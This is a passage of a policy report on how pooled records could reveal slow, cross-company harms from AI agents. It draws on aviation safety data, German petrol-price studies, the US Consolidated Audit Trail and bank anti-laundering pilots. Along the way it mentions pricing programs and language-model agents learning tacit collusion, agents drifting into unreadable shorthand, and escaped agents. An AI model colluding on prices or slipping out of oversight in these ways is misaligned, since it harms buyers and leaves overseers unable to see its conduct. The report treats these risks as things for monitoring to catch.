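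ASIAS did examine how often collision-avoidance equipment commanded pilots to climb or descend, and by that measure the airport looked better than average, with 13.9 commands per 10,000 flights near it compared with 21.7 nationally. But the equipment suppresses these commands when an aircraft descends below 900 feet, and the collision happened at about 278 feet. The equipment still gives milder traffic alerts at that height, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not save them to the recordings that airlines analyse.

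The FAA had a more direct measure, an automated system that flagged 874 encounters around the airport for review between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff classified none of them as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

Another problem was that nobody had agreed how close was too close. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) reports that the first estimates of close encounters conflicted with later ones, and that the NTSB had to form a group to resolve the differences. Analysts could count 390 encounters a month or fewer than six, depending on the distance, routes and years they chose. The NTSB has asked the FAA for an objective definition of a close encounter and a public database of encounters.

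Some people had understood the danger without these counts. After a near miss in 2013, a working group of controllers at the airport proposed moving or removing the part of the helicopter route beside it, but the FAA did not adopt the idea. The group later asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, and the FAA refused because the term applied to movements on the ground. The FAA also could not produce records of the annual route reviews that its own rules required. A drawing of the two flight paths would have shown that a helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit over the river's east bank would be only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach to the runway.

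More data sharing would have fixed part of the problem. Helicopter operators mostly did not know that their aircraft were setting off alerts in airliners, and one changed its procedures when it found out. But the NTSB lists poor data sharing and analysis only as a contributing factor. It names the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to review it or act on recommendations as part of the probable cause.

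The collision also involved some drift in how controllers worked. The NTSB describes how they gradually came to rely mainly on pilots agreeing to watch for each other to keep helicopters and aeroplanes apart. This kept traffic moving as it grew. Each approval could be within the rules while the whole arrangement became less safe. The same could happen in a market of agents, even if its operator kept complete records.

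### Flights and agents' dealings

Airlines can express a problem as a rate per 10,000 flights, which accounts for changes in traffic. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's traffic. Someone who looked only at the number of reports might have thought flying had become much safer.

Agents have no equally obvious unit for measuring failure rates. Suppose one hardware sale in 1,000 goes wrong and each sale takes 20 messages, which gives one failure per 20,000 messages. If the agents learn to close a sale in 10 messages, the failure rate per message doubles although sales are no riskier. A marketplace can avoid this problem by counting completed sales. Developers would find it harder to choose a unit, because one task may involve several agents and several companies' models, and each company could count the task differently.

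Physical distance gives aviation another advantage. The FAA had no agreed threshold, but investigators could go back to the radar data and apply several. For agents, a company can count clear breaches, such as purchases above the buyer's limit. It is much harder to say when abbreviated messages have become unreadable, or how large a price rise should cause concern. If a pool's members had deleted the conversations, the pool could not try several measures afterwards, as the investigators did.

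Delay makes this problem worse. PSA said its data took three to six months to appear in ASIAS. The NTSB found that after a delay that long, it can be hard to identify the other aircraft in an encounter, and it wants the FAA to notify everyone involved while the data still exist. If AI reports were pooled with a similar delay, developers would often be asked about incidents after their 30-day logs were gone.

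Airlines have a reason to cooperate because a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, which brought scrutiny to the whole industry. The comparison fails when companies benefit from the problem. Sellers earn more when their agents push prices up, whereas no airline profits from flying too close to helicopters. A reporting program with the airlines' membership terms would probably receive reports of escaped agents but miss gradual overcharging.

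The FAA also has technical staff, outside analysts at MITRE and its own source of data. Its radar tracked the Army's helicopters even though the Army contributed nothing to the pool. An AI developer's logs don't cover self-hosted agents that deal only with one another, and the EU's AI Office cannot observe agents' dealings independently of the companies it supervises. A marketplace operator's own record is the closest equivalent to radar, but the open web has no such record.

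The FAA had radar and experts but missed the risk, in part because it was reviewing the safety of a service it ran itself. The controllers in Washington could report hazards to NASA, but NASA has no power to correct them. Members of the working group also recalled little feedback from senior FAA managers on why the helicopter route had not been moved. A marketplace that earns a commission on each sale would be in a position similar to the FAA's if it had to judge whether prices were too high. Someone outside the marketplace would need to see the monthly counts, and the marketplace would have to be required to respond when they rose.

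## German petrol prices and the detection of a slow change

Since 31 August 2013, companies that run public petrol stations in Germany or set their prices have had to report price changes to the Market Transparency Unit for Fuels, part of the Bundeskartellamt, the country's competition authority. These reports are regulator-held telemetry because they arrive whether or not anything has gone wrong. Economists used them to find a slow change that probably came from pricing programs reacting to one another. The programs are older than today's language-model agents, but their makers say most of them ran without human intervention.

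### What stations report and who can use it

The duty covers diesel and two grades of petrol, Super E5 and Super E10, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*. Stations must report a new price "in real time", meaning within a minute. The unit passes the prices to registered information services, whose apps and websites show motorists the cheapest station nearby. In 2018 it collected prices from more than 14,750 stations, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Annual Report of Market Transparency Unit for Fuels*.

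Germany introduced the duty partly because its authorities were worried about tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high by reacting to one another without making an agreement. The Bundeskartellamt also wanted data to help it act against abuses of market power. But the first analysis of how pricing software affected this market came from outside the authority, in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024). A draft of the paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) uses prices from January 2016 to December 2018, obtained from Tankerkönig, one of the registered services.

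### Working out who had the software

Stations report their prices but not what sets them, and software companies rarely name their customers. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for sudden changes in how each station priced. Clark and Ershov (2023), in their own *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, an article summarising the accepted paper, list four measures:

- the number of price changes a day
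- the speed of response to a competitor's change
- the response to changes in the price of crude oil
- the response to local weather

For each measure, the researchers compared a station's behaviour before and after every week in a long window. They calculated an F-statistic for each week, which is larger when splitting the record at that week explains more of the variation. The week with the highest value was the most likely date of a change. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of its four dates fell within four weeks of each other.

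About 20 per cent of stations met this test. Some may have had two changes close together by chance, but the dates of such coincidences would have been spread over the whole period. Most of the dates were in the summer of 2017, when suppliers' promotional material suggests the software became widely available in Germany.

The researchers then calculated each station's margin by subtracting tax and the regional wholesale price from its pump price. Simply comparing adopters with other stations could have misled them, because a skilful manager might buy the software but would also earn higher margins without it. They therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that makes a station more likely to adopt but does not affect its margin in any other way. Their instrument was the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because if many had, headquarters was probably helping with the cost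 or the training.

The instrument would be invalid if the brands that promoted the software also raised their stations' margins by other means at the same time. In the draft, Assad and colleagues tried a second instrument, local broadband quality, and got similar but somewhat larger effects.

### One adopter and two

According to Clark and Ershov, adoption raised a station's margin by about 15 per cent on average, but only at stations with competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins did not rise when only some stations adopted. When all of them did, margins were almost 40 per cent higher than in markets with no adopters.

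The draft used a looser test for adoption, so comparing the two versions shows how much the results depend on it.

| | 2021 draft | Accepted version |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of pricing behaviour | 3 | 4 |
| Stations classed as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Average effect on an adopter's margin | About 9% | About 15% |
| Only station in its market adopts | No significant change | No increase |
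| One of two stations adopts | No change | No increase |
| Both of two stations adopt | 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% | Almost 40%, including markets where all three stations adopt |

Although the average effect changed a good deal between versions, the contrast between markets with one adopter and those with two remained. The size of the effect in fully adopting markets is less certain than its direction. MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Ershov, puts the size at 30 per cent.

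A station with no competitor is this market's closest equivalent to an agent tested alone. Someone who tested the software only at such stations, or at only one station in each town, would have concluded that it left margins unchanged.

### The year before margins rose

In the draft, margins did not begin to rise until about a year after every station in a market had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues think the programs spent this time learning that undercutting is unprofitable. When both stations in a two-station market had adopted the programs, each became more likely to respond immediately to the other's price cut by cutting its own price. Their response to price increases did not change.

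An invented example shows why fast responses matter. Two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, earning €50 an hour. One cuts its price by a cent and takes 200 litres an hour from the other, which raises its earnings to €63 an hour. Once the rival matches the cut, both earn €45, which is €5 an hour less than before. If the rival takes six hours to respond, the first station gains €78, enough to offset that loss for more than 15 hours. If the rival responds in five minutes, the gain is about €1, which offsets the loss for 13 minutes. When rivals respond that quickly, a pricing program that keeps trying such cuts will learn that they lose money, without anyone telling it to collude.

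The station's owner could not have worked this out from the station's records. Those records show when the owner installed the software, and a public app shows the rival's prices, but neither shows whether the rival had software too. A review after six months would have found no effect. When margins rose later, the owner could have credited better management or cheaper wholesale fuel, and had no reason to complain. To separate these causes, someone had to compare many markets over the same months, including markets where none, some or all of the stations had adopted the software.

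National averages would not have helped much either. If a fifth of stations earn 15 per cent more and the others earn the same, the average margin rises by 3 per cent. The draft's figures imply a margin between 8 and 9 cents a litre, so the rise is about a quarter of a cent. Other causes move prices far more. The price of E10 rose by almost 28 cents between late February and 25 March 2026, after the start of the Iran conflict, according to tuenews' *Petrol stations are only allowed to raise prices once a day* (2026).

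### Other explanations

The researchers inferred adoption and never observed it, which is the study's weakest point. Their draft cites a German trade magazine, which reported in December 2017 that software from the Danish company a2i Systems had been available in Germany since that summer. The company told the researchers that it had never been active there. Harrington (2024) nevertheless writes that German stations widely adopted a2i's software. The pattern could be due to other suppliers, at least one of which had contracts with German brands, or to a change in pricing policy that several brands made in the summer of 2017 without buying any software.

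Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software. A census would test the inference and show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. If they did, the supplier might be coordinating its customers' prices, which would call for a different remedy than if separate programs were adapting to each other.

Even if the software did raise margins, it may not have done so by learning to collude. Better demand forecasts could also raise them, although margins should then have risen at stations without competitors too. It is harder to rule out an explanation from Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, who show mathematically that two pricing strategies can lead to near-monopoly prices even though neither contains an explicit threat to punish a price cut. Buyers would pay much the same with or without such threats, but an investigator who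 looked only for punishment would clear both programs.

The speed of learning is another difficulty. The best-known simulations of algorithmic collusion, which Calvano and colleagues published in 2020, needed about a million steps before prices settled. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) notes that German petrol prices changed about once an hour on average. At that rate, a million steps would take 114 years. Either the commercial programs learned much faster than the simulated ones, or something else explains the year's delay. *Convergence to collusion* uses a more modern learning method to address this problem.

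The draft's data also end too early, in December 2018, to establish whether the change became entrenched. If both stations in a market adopted in the summer of 2017 and margins began to rise a year later, the data include only about six months of higher margins.

### Whether public prices help sellers coordinate

The data that revealed the change may also have helped to cause it. A station can't match a rival's cut within minutes unless it learns of the cut that quickly, and the reporting duty ensures that it can. Oil & Gas 360's *Artificial intelligence is micro adjusting gasoline prices to capture daily margin* cites a 2016 discussion paper from Düsseldorf which estimated that live reporting had raised German prices by 1.2 to 3.3 cents a litre. The upper figure is about the same as the draft's estimate for two adopters.

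Assad and colleagues describe the evidence on this point as conflicting. The Bundeskartellamt told the Center for Data Innovation that five companies already had systems for monitoring prices and reacting promptly, so publication may have made less difference to them than to small independent stations. Publication also doesn't explain the contrast between markets with one adopter and those with two, because every station in the study had to report its prices throughout. An authority that collected prices from AI agents could avoid much of the problem by releasing them to researchers after a delay. In Germany, a delay would defeat the purpose of publication, which is to help motorists find cheap petrol.

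In February 2025, the Bundeskartellamt's president, Andreas Mundt, said that frequent price changes were nevertheless making it harder for consumers to compare stations. Since 1 April 2026, stations have been allowed to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can lower them at any time. Rengier and Preetz (2026) report in *Tackling High Fuel Prices* fines of up to €100,000 for violations.

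The government introduced this rule in response to the spring's price spike, not to pricing software, but it will complicate any repeat of the study because the number of daily price changes will have shifted at thousands of stations on the same date. The rule might also discourage cuts, since a station that lowers its price in the afternoon cannot raise it again until noon the next day.

### Later experiments, including language models

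Later laboratory work gives mixed support to the worry about collusion. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), people playing a market game could choose whether to use a pricing algorithm. Fewer used it as they gained experience, and there was only limited evidence that it encouraged collusion. Studies that give every seller an algorithm from the start may therefore overstate the risk. German station owners also chose whether to use an algorithm, but most who did seem to have left the software alone once it was running.

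Language models can influence prices without setting them. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) describes an experiment in which people design a pricing rule with help from a chat assistant. The instructions warn that constant undercutting can start a race to the bottom, and suggest matching the other player's price or resetting your own price to the maximum when it falls too low. Sellers who took such advice from the same assistant could end up with similar rules before their programs interacted.

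In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, where language models set the prices, prices rose most with two or three patient agents. The German effect was also clearest in markets of that size. The similarity is suggestive, but the German programs worked differently, and the researchers who studied them did not measure the programs' patience.

In most of this research, all sellers use the same algorithm. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), which studies markets of different language models, identifies this as a gap. It also cites work by Brown and MacKay in which faster pricing technology raised every seller's prices even though only some sellers had it. The German finding that a single adopter makes no difference may therefore not hold in other markets.

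### Why the change was detectable

Petrol prices are unusually easy to compare because a litre of Super E5 is nearly the same product everywhere, and researchers can use a published wholesale price to remove most of the effect of crude oil prices. Servers differ in specification, warranty and delivery, so a hardware marketplace would have to compare prices for the same model on the same terms.

Complete coverage was also essential. If a fifth of stations adopt the software independently of one another, both stations will have adopted it in only 4 per cent of two-station markets, or about four in a sample of 100. The record also had to include stations without the software, for comparison, and go back far enough to show how the adopters had priced before they adopted it.

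The prices were available through Tankerkönig, so the researchers didn't need the authority's permission to work with them. In aviation, by contrast, contributors to the pooled data can control what outsiders publish. Detection was still slow despite this access. Assad and colleagues were presenting results by 2020, about three years after the software arrived, although the unit had received every price within a minute.

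Detection also did not lead to an obvious remedy. Clark and Ershov explain that a company that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law in most jurisdictions, because the law requires evidence of communication between rivals. They suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high.

The German record has no equivalent of a counterparty label, which here would be a field naming the program that set each price. With such a field, nobody would have needed to infer adoption from four measures of behaviour, and the dispute about a2i would not have arisen. Regulators can require fields like this. They designed the Consolidated Audit Trail of US share trading, a much larger record, to identify who is behind each order.

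## The Consolidated Audit Trail of US share trading

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) records what happens to every order for US shares or share options, from when a broker receives it until it is traded or cancelled. Like the German petrol register, it is telemetry held by regulators, but it is far larger, and its records include codes for the customer and the firms involved. In 2010, a market crash that lasted minutes took months to explain. Two years later, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, required the CAT.

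### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones share index fell about 700 points and recovered, all within 20 minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures, later named a single automated trade worth $4.1 billion as the trigger, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Flash Crash Panel Meets to Review CFTC-SEC Report* (2010). The two agencies published preliminary findings after 12 days but did not publish their full report until 1 October (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

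Scattered records caused the delay. Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction* describes dozens of regulators spending four months on separate audit trails kept by the exchanges and by FINRA, the brokers' supervisor. The records did not match, and some were inaccurate or hard to obtain. SEC adviser Gregg Berman recalled in Markets Media's *SEC Trading and Markets Roundtable* (2012) that most people had imagined the agency watching the whole market on a big computer, which it did not have.

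Regulators could already ask brokers for electronic lists of completed trades, but these lists left out cancelled orders, so they didn't show when a trader placed large orders to give a false impression of demand and then cancelled them. FINRA's own trail did include orders. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that joining this trail to the exchanges' data was slow and error-prone, partly because different systems often had no field in common. Two companies trying to join their agents' logs would face the same difficulty.

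The crash strengthened the case for the CAT, but another SEC official told Markets Media that the agency had largely prepared the proposal before the crash and that its publication a few weeks afterward was a coincidence.

### Following one order

Suppose an investor asks a broker to buy 1,000 shares, and the broker passes the order to a second firm, which sends it to an exchange. The CAT assembles the history like this:

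1. The broker reports receiving the order, with the time, the terms, and codes for itself and the customer.
2. The broker reports sending the order on, and the second firm reports receiving it. The second firm and the exchange do the same at the next handoff.
3. The exchange reports whether the order traded, and any change or cancellation.
4. Everyone files these reports by 8 a.m. on the next trading day.
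5. The central database matches the order identifiers in the reports, joins them into a chain and gives the chain a single number.
6. A customer code connects this order with others that the same investor placed through different brokers.

Firms must also synchronise their clocks. If the broker's clock ran two seconds fast, the history could show the exchange completing the purchase before the broker sent the order.

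The SEC at first wanted each order to carry one identifier throughout its life and wanted reports in real time, a design it estimated would cost about $4 billion to build. It dropped both requirements in the final rule and let the database link the records afterwards (SEC, 2012). Without real-time reports, the CAT cannot help anyone stop a crash in progress, but a day's delay hardly matters for a change that takes months.

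The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT, and a FINRA subsidiary runs it. Each exchange has one vote, so a group that owns several exchanges has several votes. FINRA has complained that four such groups hold 21 of the 27 votes. Only authorised regulatory staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges may query the data, and only for regulatory purposes. Outside economists, like those who found the change in German petrol prices, cannot query it.

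### Fourteen years to full operation

The SEC proposed the CAT in 2010, adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the detailed plan in 2016. In July 2024, the exchanges and FINRA reported that the CAT was fully operational. If a regulator proposed a similar record for AI agents in 2027 and it took as long, it would be complete in 2041.

The plan's forecast was 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, or about 611 billion per trading day. The SEC had estimated running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. That is about $1.60 per million records, less than half the $3.80 implied by the plan, so the overrun reflects the volume of trading more than the cost of handling each record.

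The CAT's budget for 2026 is about $156 million. Some of the savings came from keeping data for less time. The law firm Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025) describes a cut in the retention period from six years to five, and in March 2026 the SEC allowed the operators to delete everything older than three years (SEC, 2026). The draft petrol study used exactly three years of prices, so the CAT may no longer hold enough data to reveal a slower change in share trading.

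### What regulators have found with it

The SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Front-running means trading ahead of someone else's large order to profit from the price movement it will cause. Regulators also use the CAT to investigate traders who place orders they intend to cancel, because no other source tracks orders across all the exchanges.

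One proposed use of the CAT addresses a problem much like fragmented visibility among AI agents. Anyone who trades two million shares in a day must register with the SEC as a large trader. A customer who trades 700,000 shares through each of three brokers passes that threshold, but each broker sees only a third of the activity. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, argued that the SEC could find such customers by adding up the trades under each customer code. The SEC has since removed large traders' registration numbers from the CAT to save money, and has asked whether this method would still work.

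These examples support the claim that joined records reveal conduct no single firm can see. They are weaker evidence about drift, because in each case the regulator is looking for a particular trader and knows what the misconduct looks like. *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026) reports that the exchanges, which help pay for the CAT, nevertheless told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback".

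### Names, lawsuits and the risk of a breach

The 2016 plan would have put investors' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the database. In 2020 the SEC waived the requirement to collect social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers, and in February 2025 it did the same for Americans' names, addresses and years of birth. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the operators delete the customer details they already held.

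The customer code remains, so a regulator can still follow one unnamed person across brokers, but has to ask a broker for the name. This protects investors from casual browsing but moves some of the risk to the brokers' replies. The Financial Information Forum warned that one reply through the older request system could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted social security numbers.

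Someone who broke into the CAT would no longer find names, but could still learn firms' trading strategies from the records. The operators must encrypt the data, check users' identities and log their activity. Regulators can download data, and in April the SEC asked whether it should tighten controls on those copies.

The American Securities Association, which represents financial firms, argued that the earlier collection of personal data violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. A class action in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, disputes the SEC's authority to require the CAT at all. At the SEC's request, the court agreed in February 2026 to keep the case on hold until 15 July. Deleting the names weakens the privacy complaint but doesn't resolve the dispute over the SEC's authority.

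### Who pays

In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that let the exchanges pass their entire share of the costs to brokers. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck it down on 25 July 2025. InvestmentNews' *Court strikes down SEC CAT funding plan, puts broker-dealer costs under fire* reports that the judges faulted the SEC for not explaining the change and for relying on cost estimates from 2016. Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) notes that the ruling left the database intact.

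The exchanges then kept the CAT running on reserves collected under the rejected model. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, demanded the return of $119 million (Corso, 2026, *Citadel Securities Lobbies SEC For $119M CAT Fee Refund*), but the SEC declined to stop the spending immediately. In March 2026 the SEC approved a two-year funding model that divides the cost of each trade equally among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker (FindKnowDo, *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*). Citadel and the American Securities Association challenged that model in the same appeals court within days.

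On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to take direct control of the CAT and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers and exchanges would report much the same information as they do now. Katten's *Letting the CAT in* points out that the industry and its customers would still pay, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which would probably pass them on. The proposal is open for comment until at least January 2027. In August, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

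### A minimal record for AI agents

Nobody needs the text of every conversation to build something similar for agents. A minimal record could contain the time, an agent identifier, a counterparty label, the type of action and the outcome. The CAT's design suggests adding a reference number for the deal, so that a central body could match the two sides' reports. For the hardware purchase, the buyer's side might file this:

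| Field | Example | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March, 14:03:07 | Timestamps in ordinary logs | A common rule for clocks |
| Agent identifier | Buyer's agent 4471 | Voluntary web markers; recognition of agents in some card payments | A widely trusted issuer |
| Counterparty label | Seller's agent, OpenAI model | Account records at some marketplaces | The model's developer, in most logs |
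| Type of action | Accepts an offer | Published conventions for logging agents' actions and tool calls | An agreed list of commercial actions |
| Outcome | Goods arrived late | Payment and delivery records | Agreed codes, and a link to the agents' logs |
| Deal reference | 90218 | Order numbers within one marketplace | A reference that works across companies |

Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. If each of the million monthly interactions in the invented market produced 20 records from each side, the store would receive 40 million records a month, which is about as many as the CAT receives in six seconds on average.

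Requiring both sides to report would solve at least one of the earlier problems. If two agents understand "delivery in two weeks" differently, the buyer may record a delivery as late while the seller records it as on time. A central body could count such contradictions for each pair of developers without reading any messages, and a rising count would be a reason to look at the conversations. As the worked example showed, the counterparty label also makes it possible to detect a small change with far less data.

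The records would miss some of the most important changes. If hardware prices rose 30 per cent over a year, the records would show only completed sales, because they don't include prices. Adding prices would help only if the records also included a precise product code. If agents adopted a shorthand, the records might show fewer messages per sale, but not that people could no longer read them. They would show more rejected job applicants, but not that those applicants were over 50. Recording applicants' ages would reintroduce the kind of personal data that the SEC has just removed from the CAT.

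### Why a conversation is harder to record than a trade

An order to buy shares is already structured data, because an exchange's computer can only act on an order that names a security, a quantity and usually a price. An AI agent, by contrast, might write, "We could probably manage two weeks if you took all ten." That could be an offer, a condition or a way of keeping the conversation going, and somebody has to decide how to classify it. If two developers use different classifiers, they will report different numbers of offers from identical conversations. If a developer updates its classifier, its agents' behaviour could also appear to change when it hasn't.

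Share trading has a milder version of this problem. The CAT accepts several data formats, and SEC staff report that converting them makes the data harder to interpret. The SEC says it has already changed the reporting requirements in some areas, including spoken activity on exchange floors.

It would therefore be easiest to start with actions that already have a fixed form, such as payments, signed orders and calls to software tools. Different companies could then count the same things, but this would leave out the negotiation between agents, where an unusual convention might first appear.

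Coverage of AI agents would still be much poorer than coverage of share trading, where orders reach the exchanges through registered brokers and regulators can require each broker to report. An agent on the open web needs no broker. A law could instead require marketplaces and payment companies to report. This would cover self-hosted agents whenever they used those services, but it would miss messages that the agents sent each other directly.

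### The objection from state surveillance

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market campaign group, calls the CAT "one of the most intrusive surveillance programs in the financial sector" in *Victory for liberty*. The SEC itself has asked what would stop an official from misusing the data to monitor someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". The November proposal would remove the exchanges as owners and leave the SEC in direct control.

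A record of agents' dealings could expose much more of a person's life than a record of share trades does. Even if it left out the content of messages, it might show that someone's agent had contacted a clinic, a divorce lawyer and a trade union in the same week. Replacing the person's name with a code offers limited protection. An official who knew that a politician had booked a certain hotel on a certain night could use that booking to find the politician's code and read every other entry under it.

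Governments have sometimes been unable to use the data they collect because they lacked the staff to read it. Language models make a lack of staff less of a limit, and the SEC has asked whether AI should change the rules for using the CAT. A government could also use a record of AI agents' activity against companies, for example by choosing to investigate a developer it disliked. Legal limits on what the record may be used for help only while officials obey them and legislators keep them.

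Supporters can reply that companies already hold these records and that without a public body, nobody would look for harm across companies, but this does not justify giving the state every entry. Monthly failure rates for each pair of developers can be calculated from counterparty labels and outcomes, without a permanent code for each person's agent. Companies could keep the detailed records and release particular ones under a court order, much as brokers now keep the names behind the CAT's customer codes. Agents acting for private individuals could be left out of the scheme.

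Such limits could hide some wrongdoing. Without lasting identifiers, an authority could miss three agents trading in a circle, just as the SEC could not find the customer with three brokers if the customer's code changed from one broker to the next. The case for a central store of individual dealings is weak if the aim is only to find slow changes in simple rates, but a government that also wanted to find individual wrongdoers would need the more intrusive record.

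## Banks that pool transactions to find money laundering

Money launderers hide the origin of criminal money by moving it through accounts at several banks, so each bank sees only part of the trail, and that part looks ordinary. Banks and central banks have tested whether combining payment records reveals these trails. Their work is the closest tested parallel to searching for a pattern spread across several AI developers' logs, and it raised much the same privacy objection as the CAT.

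### A trail through four banks

Suppose a cleaning company with an account at Bank A holds €12,000 from a fraud. It pays €6,000 each to a customer of Bank B and a customer of Bank C, and labels both payments as subcontracting. Two days later, each of them pays €5,700 to a consultancy with an account at Bank D. The fraudster owns the consultancy and uses the money to buy a car.

Bank A sees a company paying two contractors, and Bank D sees a consultancy with two clients. Banks B and C each see a customer who received some money and spent most of it. Someone with all four records would see €12,000 leave the company in two payments and reach the consultancy within days, less the €600 the couriers kept. Real schemes can use many more accounts and cross several borders.

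### Project Aurora

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, tested how much more money laundering an investigator finds when they can see more of the payments. Its *Project Aurora* (2023) used synthetic data, invented to resemble real records, that covers two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 financial institutions in six countries.

The researchers first mapped who would normally pay whom, such as employers paying their staff. They then simulated payments day by day and compared the result with real statistics. They added two kinds of laundering to the simulation. In the first, as in the four-bank example, money spreads out through layers of accounts and then gathers again, shrinking a little at each step. The second, called smurfing, breaks large sums into payments small enough to avoid reporting rules.

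They then tried to find the launderers with fixed rules, which many banks use today, and with four machine-learning models. They tested each method on payments from one institution, from one country, and from all six countries. The best model, which learns from the links between accounts, found about 80 per cent of the launderers when it had payments from all six countries.

The researchers got that result without privacy protection. In a second experiment, they encrypted identities and added random noise to the other data before pooling everything. They also tried federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by exchanging changes to it, while keeping their payment records to themselves. BIS had first hoped to encrypt everything and compute on the encrypted data, but the files became too large to handle.

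| Arrangement | Launderers found | False alarms, compared with fixed rules at single banks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, each bank alone | Up to 25% | – |
| Machine learning, each bank alone | More than twice as many as fixed rules | About 40% fewer |
| One protected pool per country | About 60% | Nearly as large a reduction as with one pool for all countries |
| National pools that also train a shared model | About 70% | Over 75% fewer |
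| One protected pool for all countries | About 75% | About 80% fewer |
| No pool; banks only train a shared model | Slightly under 70% | About 40% fewer |

BIS's web page *Project Aurora* reports up to three times more laundering found and up to 80 per cent fewer false alarms. Both gains are for a single pool covering all countries, compared with fixed rules at individual banks. BIS cites estimates that 90 to 95 per cent of the alerts from such rules are false. If a bank had 1,000 alerts, 950 of them false, and both gains carried over in full, it would have 150 real cases and 190 false alarms. More than half of its alerts would still be false, but its investigators would have 340 to read instead of 1,000.

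### How much of the gain came from pooling

Much of the improvement came from better software. Machine learning inside single banks found more than twice as many launderers as fixed rules did, without the banks sharing any data. If it found a little over 50 per cent of launderers, the protected pool for all countries found at most one and a half times as many as single banks did, and a national pool found only slightly more than single banks. Pooling made a bigger difference to false alarms. For every 100 that the fixed rules produced, machine learning at single banks produced about 60 and the pool for all countries about 20.

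These comparisons are rough because BIS's figures are not entirely consistent. BIS reports that national pools with a shared model found 70 per cent of launderers, which is nearly three times the 25 per cent baseline, but elsewhere it describes this result as almost twice the baseline.

The most attractive arrangement for privacy was the one in which banks kept their payment records to themselves and trained only a shared model. It found more launderers than banks working alone but didn't reduce false alarms any further. It also tended to identify individual launderers without the links between them, because no participant could follow money into another bank. AI developers that trained a shared detector in this way might each recognise more bad deals in their own logs but still not connect the two halves of a deal. Adding privacy protection to the full pool weakened detection much less,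 lowering the share of launderers found from 80 per cent to 75 per cent.

### What invented payments cannot show

The researchers added the laundering patterns to the data themselves, so they knew which patterns it contained. They also assumed that every bank filled in the same fields, with no entries missing, and that laundering patterns stayed stable over time. Real launderers change their methods when banks start catching them, and real banks often never learn which of their alerts were right. The results are therefore good evidence that seeing transactions from more banks helps detect known patterns, but weak evidence of how many real launderers a pool would catch.

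The time limit matters more for AI agents. No laundering scheme in the data lasted longer than 14 days, so a developer's 30-day logs could contain a whole scheme. They would not contain a year of gradual drift in an agent's behaviour, and a model designed for stable patterns might reset its baseline each month to match the slightly changed behaviour.

*Project Hertha*, a second and later simulation by BIS, run with the Bank of England, tested what the operator of a payment system could add. It used 1.8 million invented accounts at eight banks and 308 million payments over a year. The operator sees payments between all the banks but knows less about each customer, much as a marketplace operator sees every deal but not the agents' reasoning. Working alone, the payment system operator found 39 per cent of illicit accounts, while the banks found 44 per cent. When the banks also used the operator's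 findings, they caught 12 per cent more illicit accounts, which would bring their share to about 49 per cent.

The operator's view helped more with unfamiliar schemes. The improvement was 26 per cent for the three of ten laundering patterns that the researchers withheld from training. But models trained on confirmed cases did far better than models that only looked for anything unusual. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to find drift by searching pooled logs for oddities, because there are hardly any confirmed cases of drift to train on.

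In July 2025, BIS announced a second phase of Aurora, which would include a series of real-world trials using real payments. It asked banks and others for case studies and planned a workshop in Stockholm that October. At that point, it had not reported results from a live trial. Dutch banks had already tried pooling real payments but had stopped.

### What happened in the Netherlands

ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos Bank and de Volksbank founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL) in July 2020. Together they handled 9.8 billion payments a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch banking's transaction monitoring utility gets green light*. Dutch law did not let banks outsource their monitoring duty, and Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) reports that the founders expected parliament to change the law.

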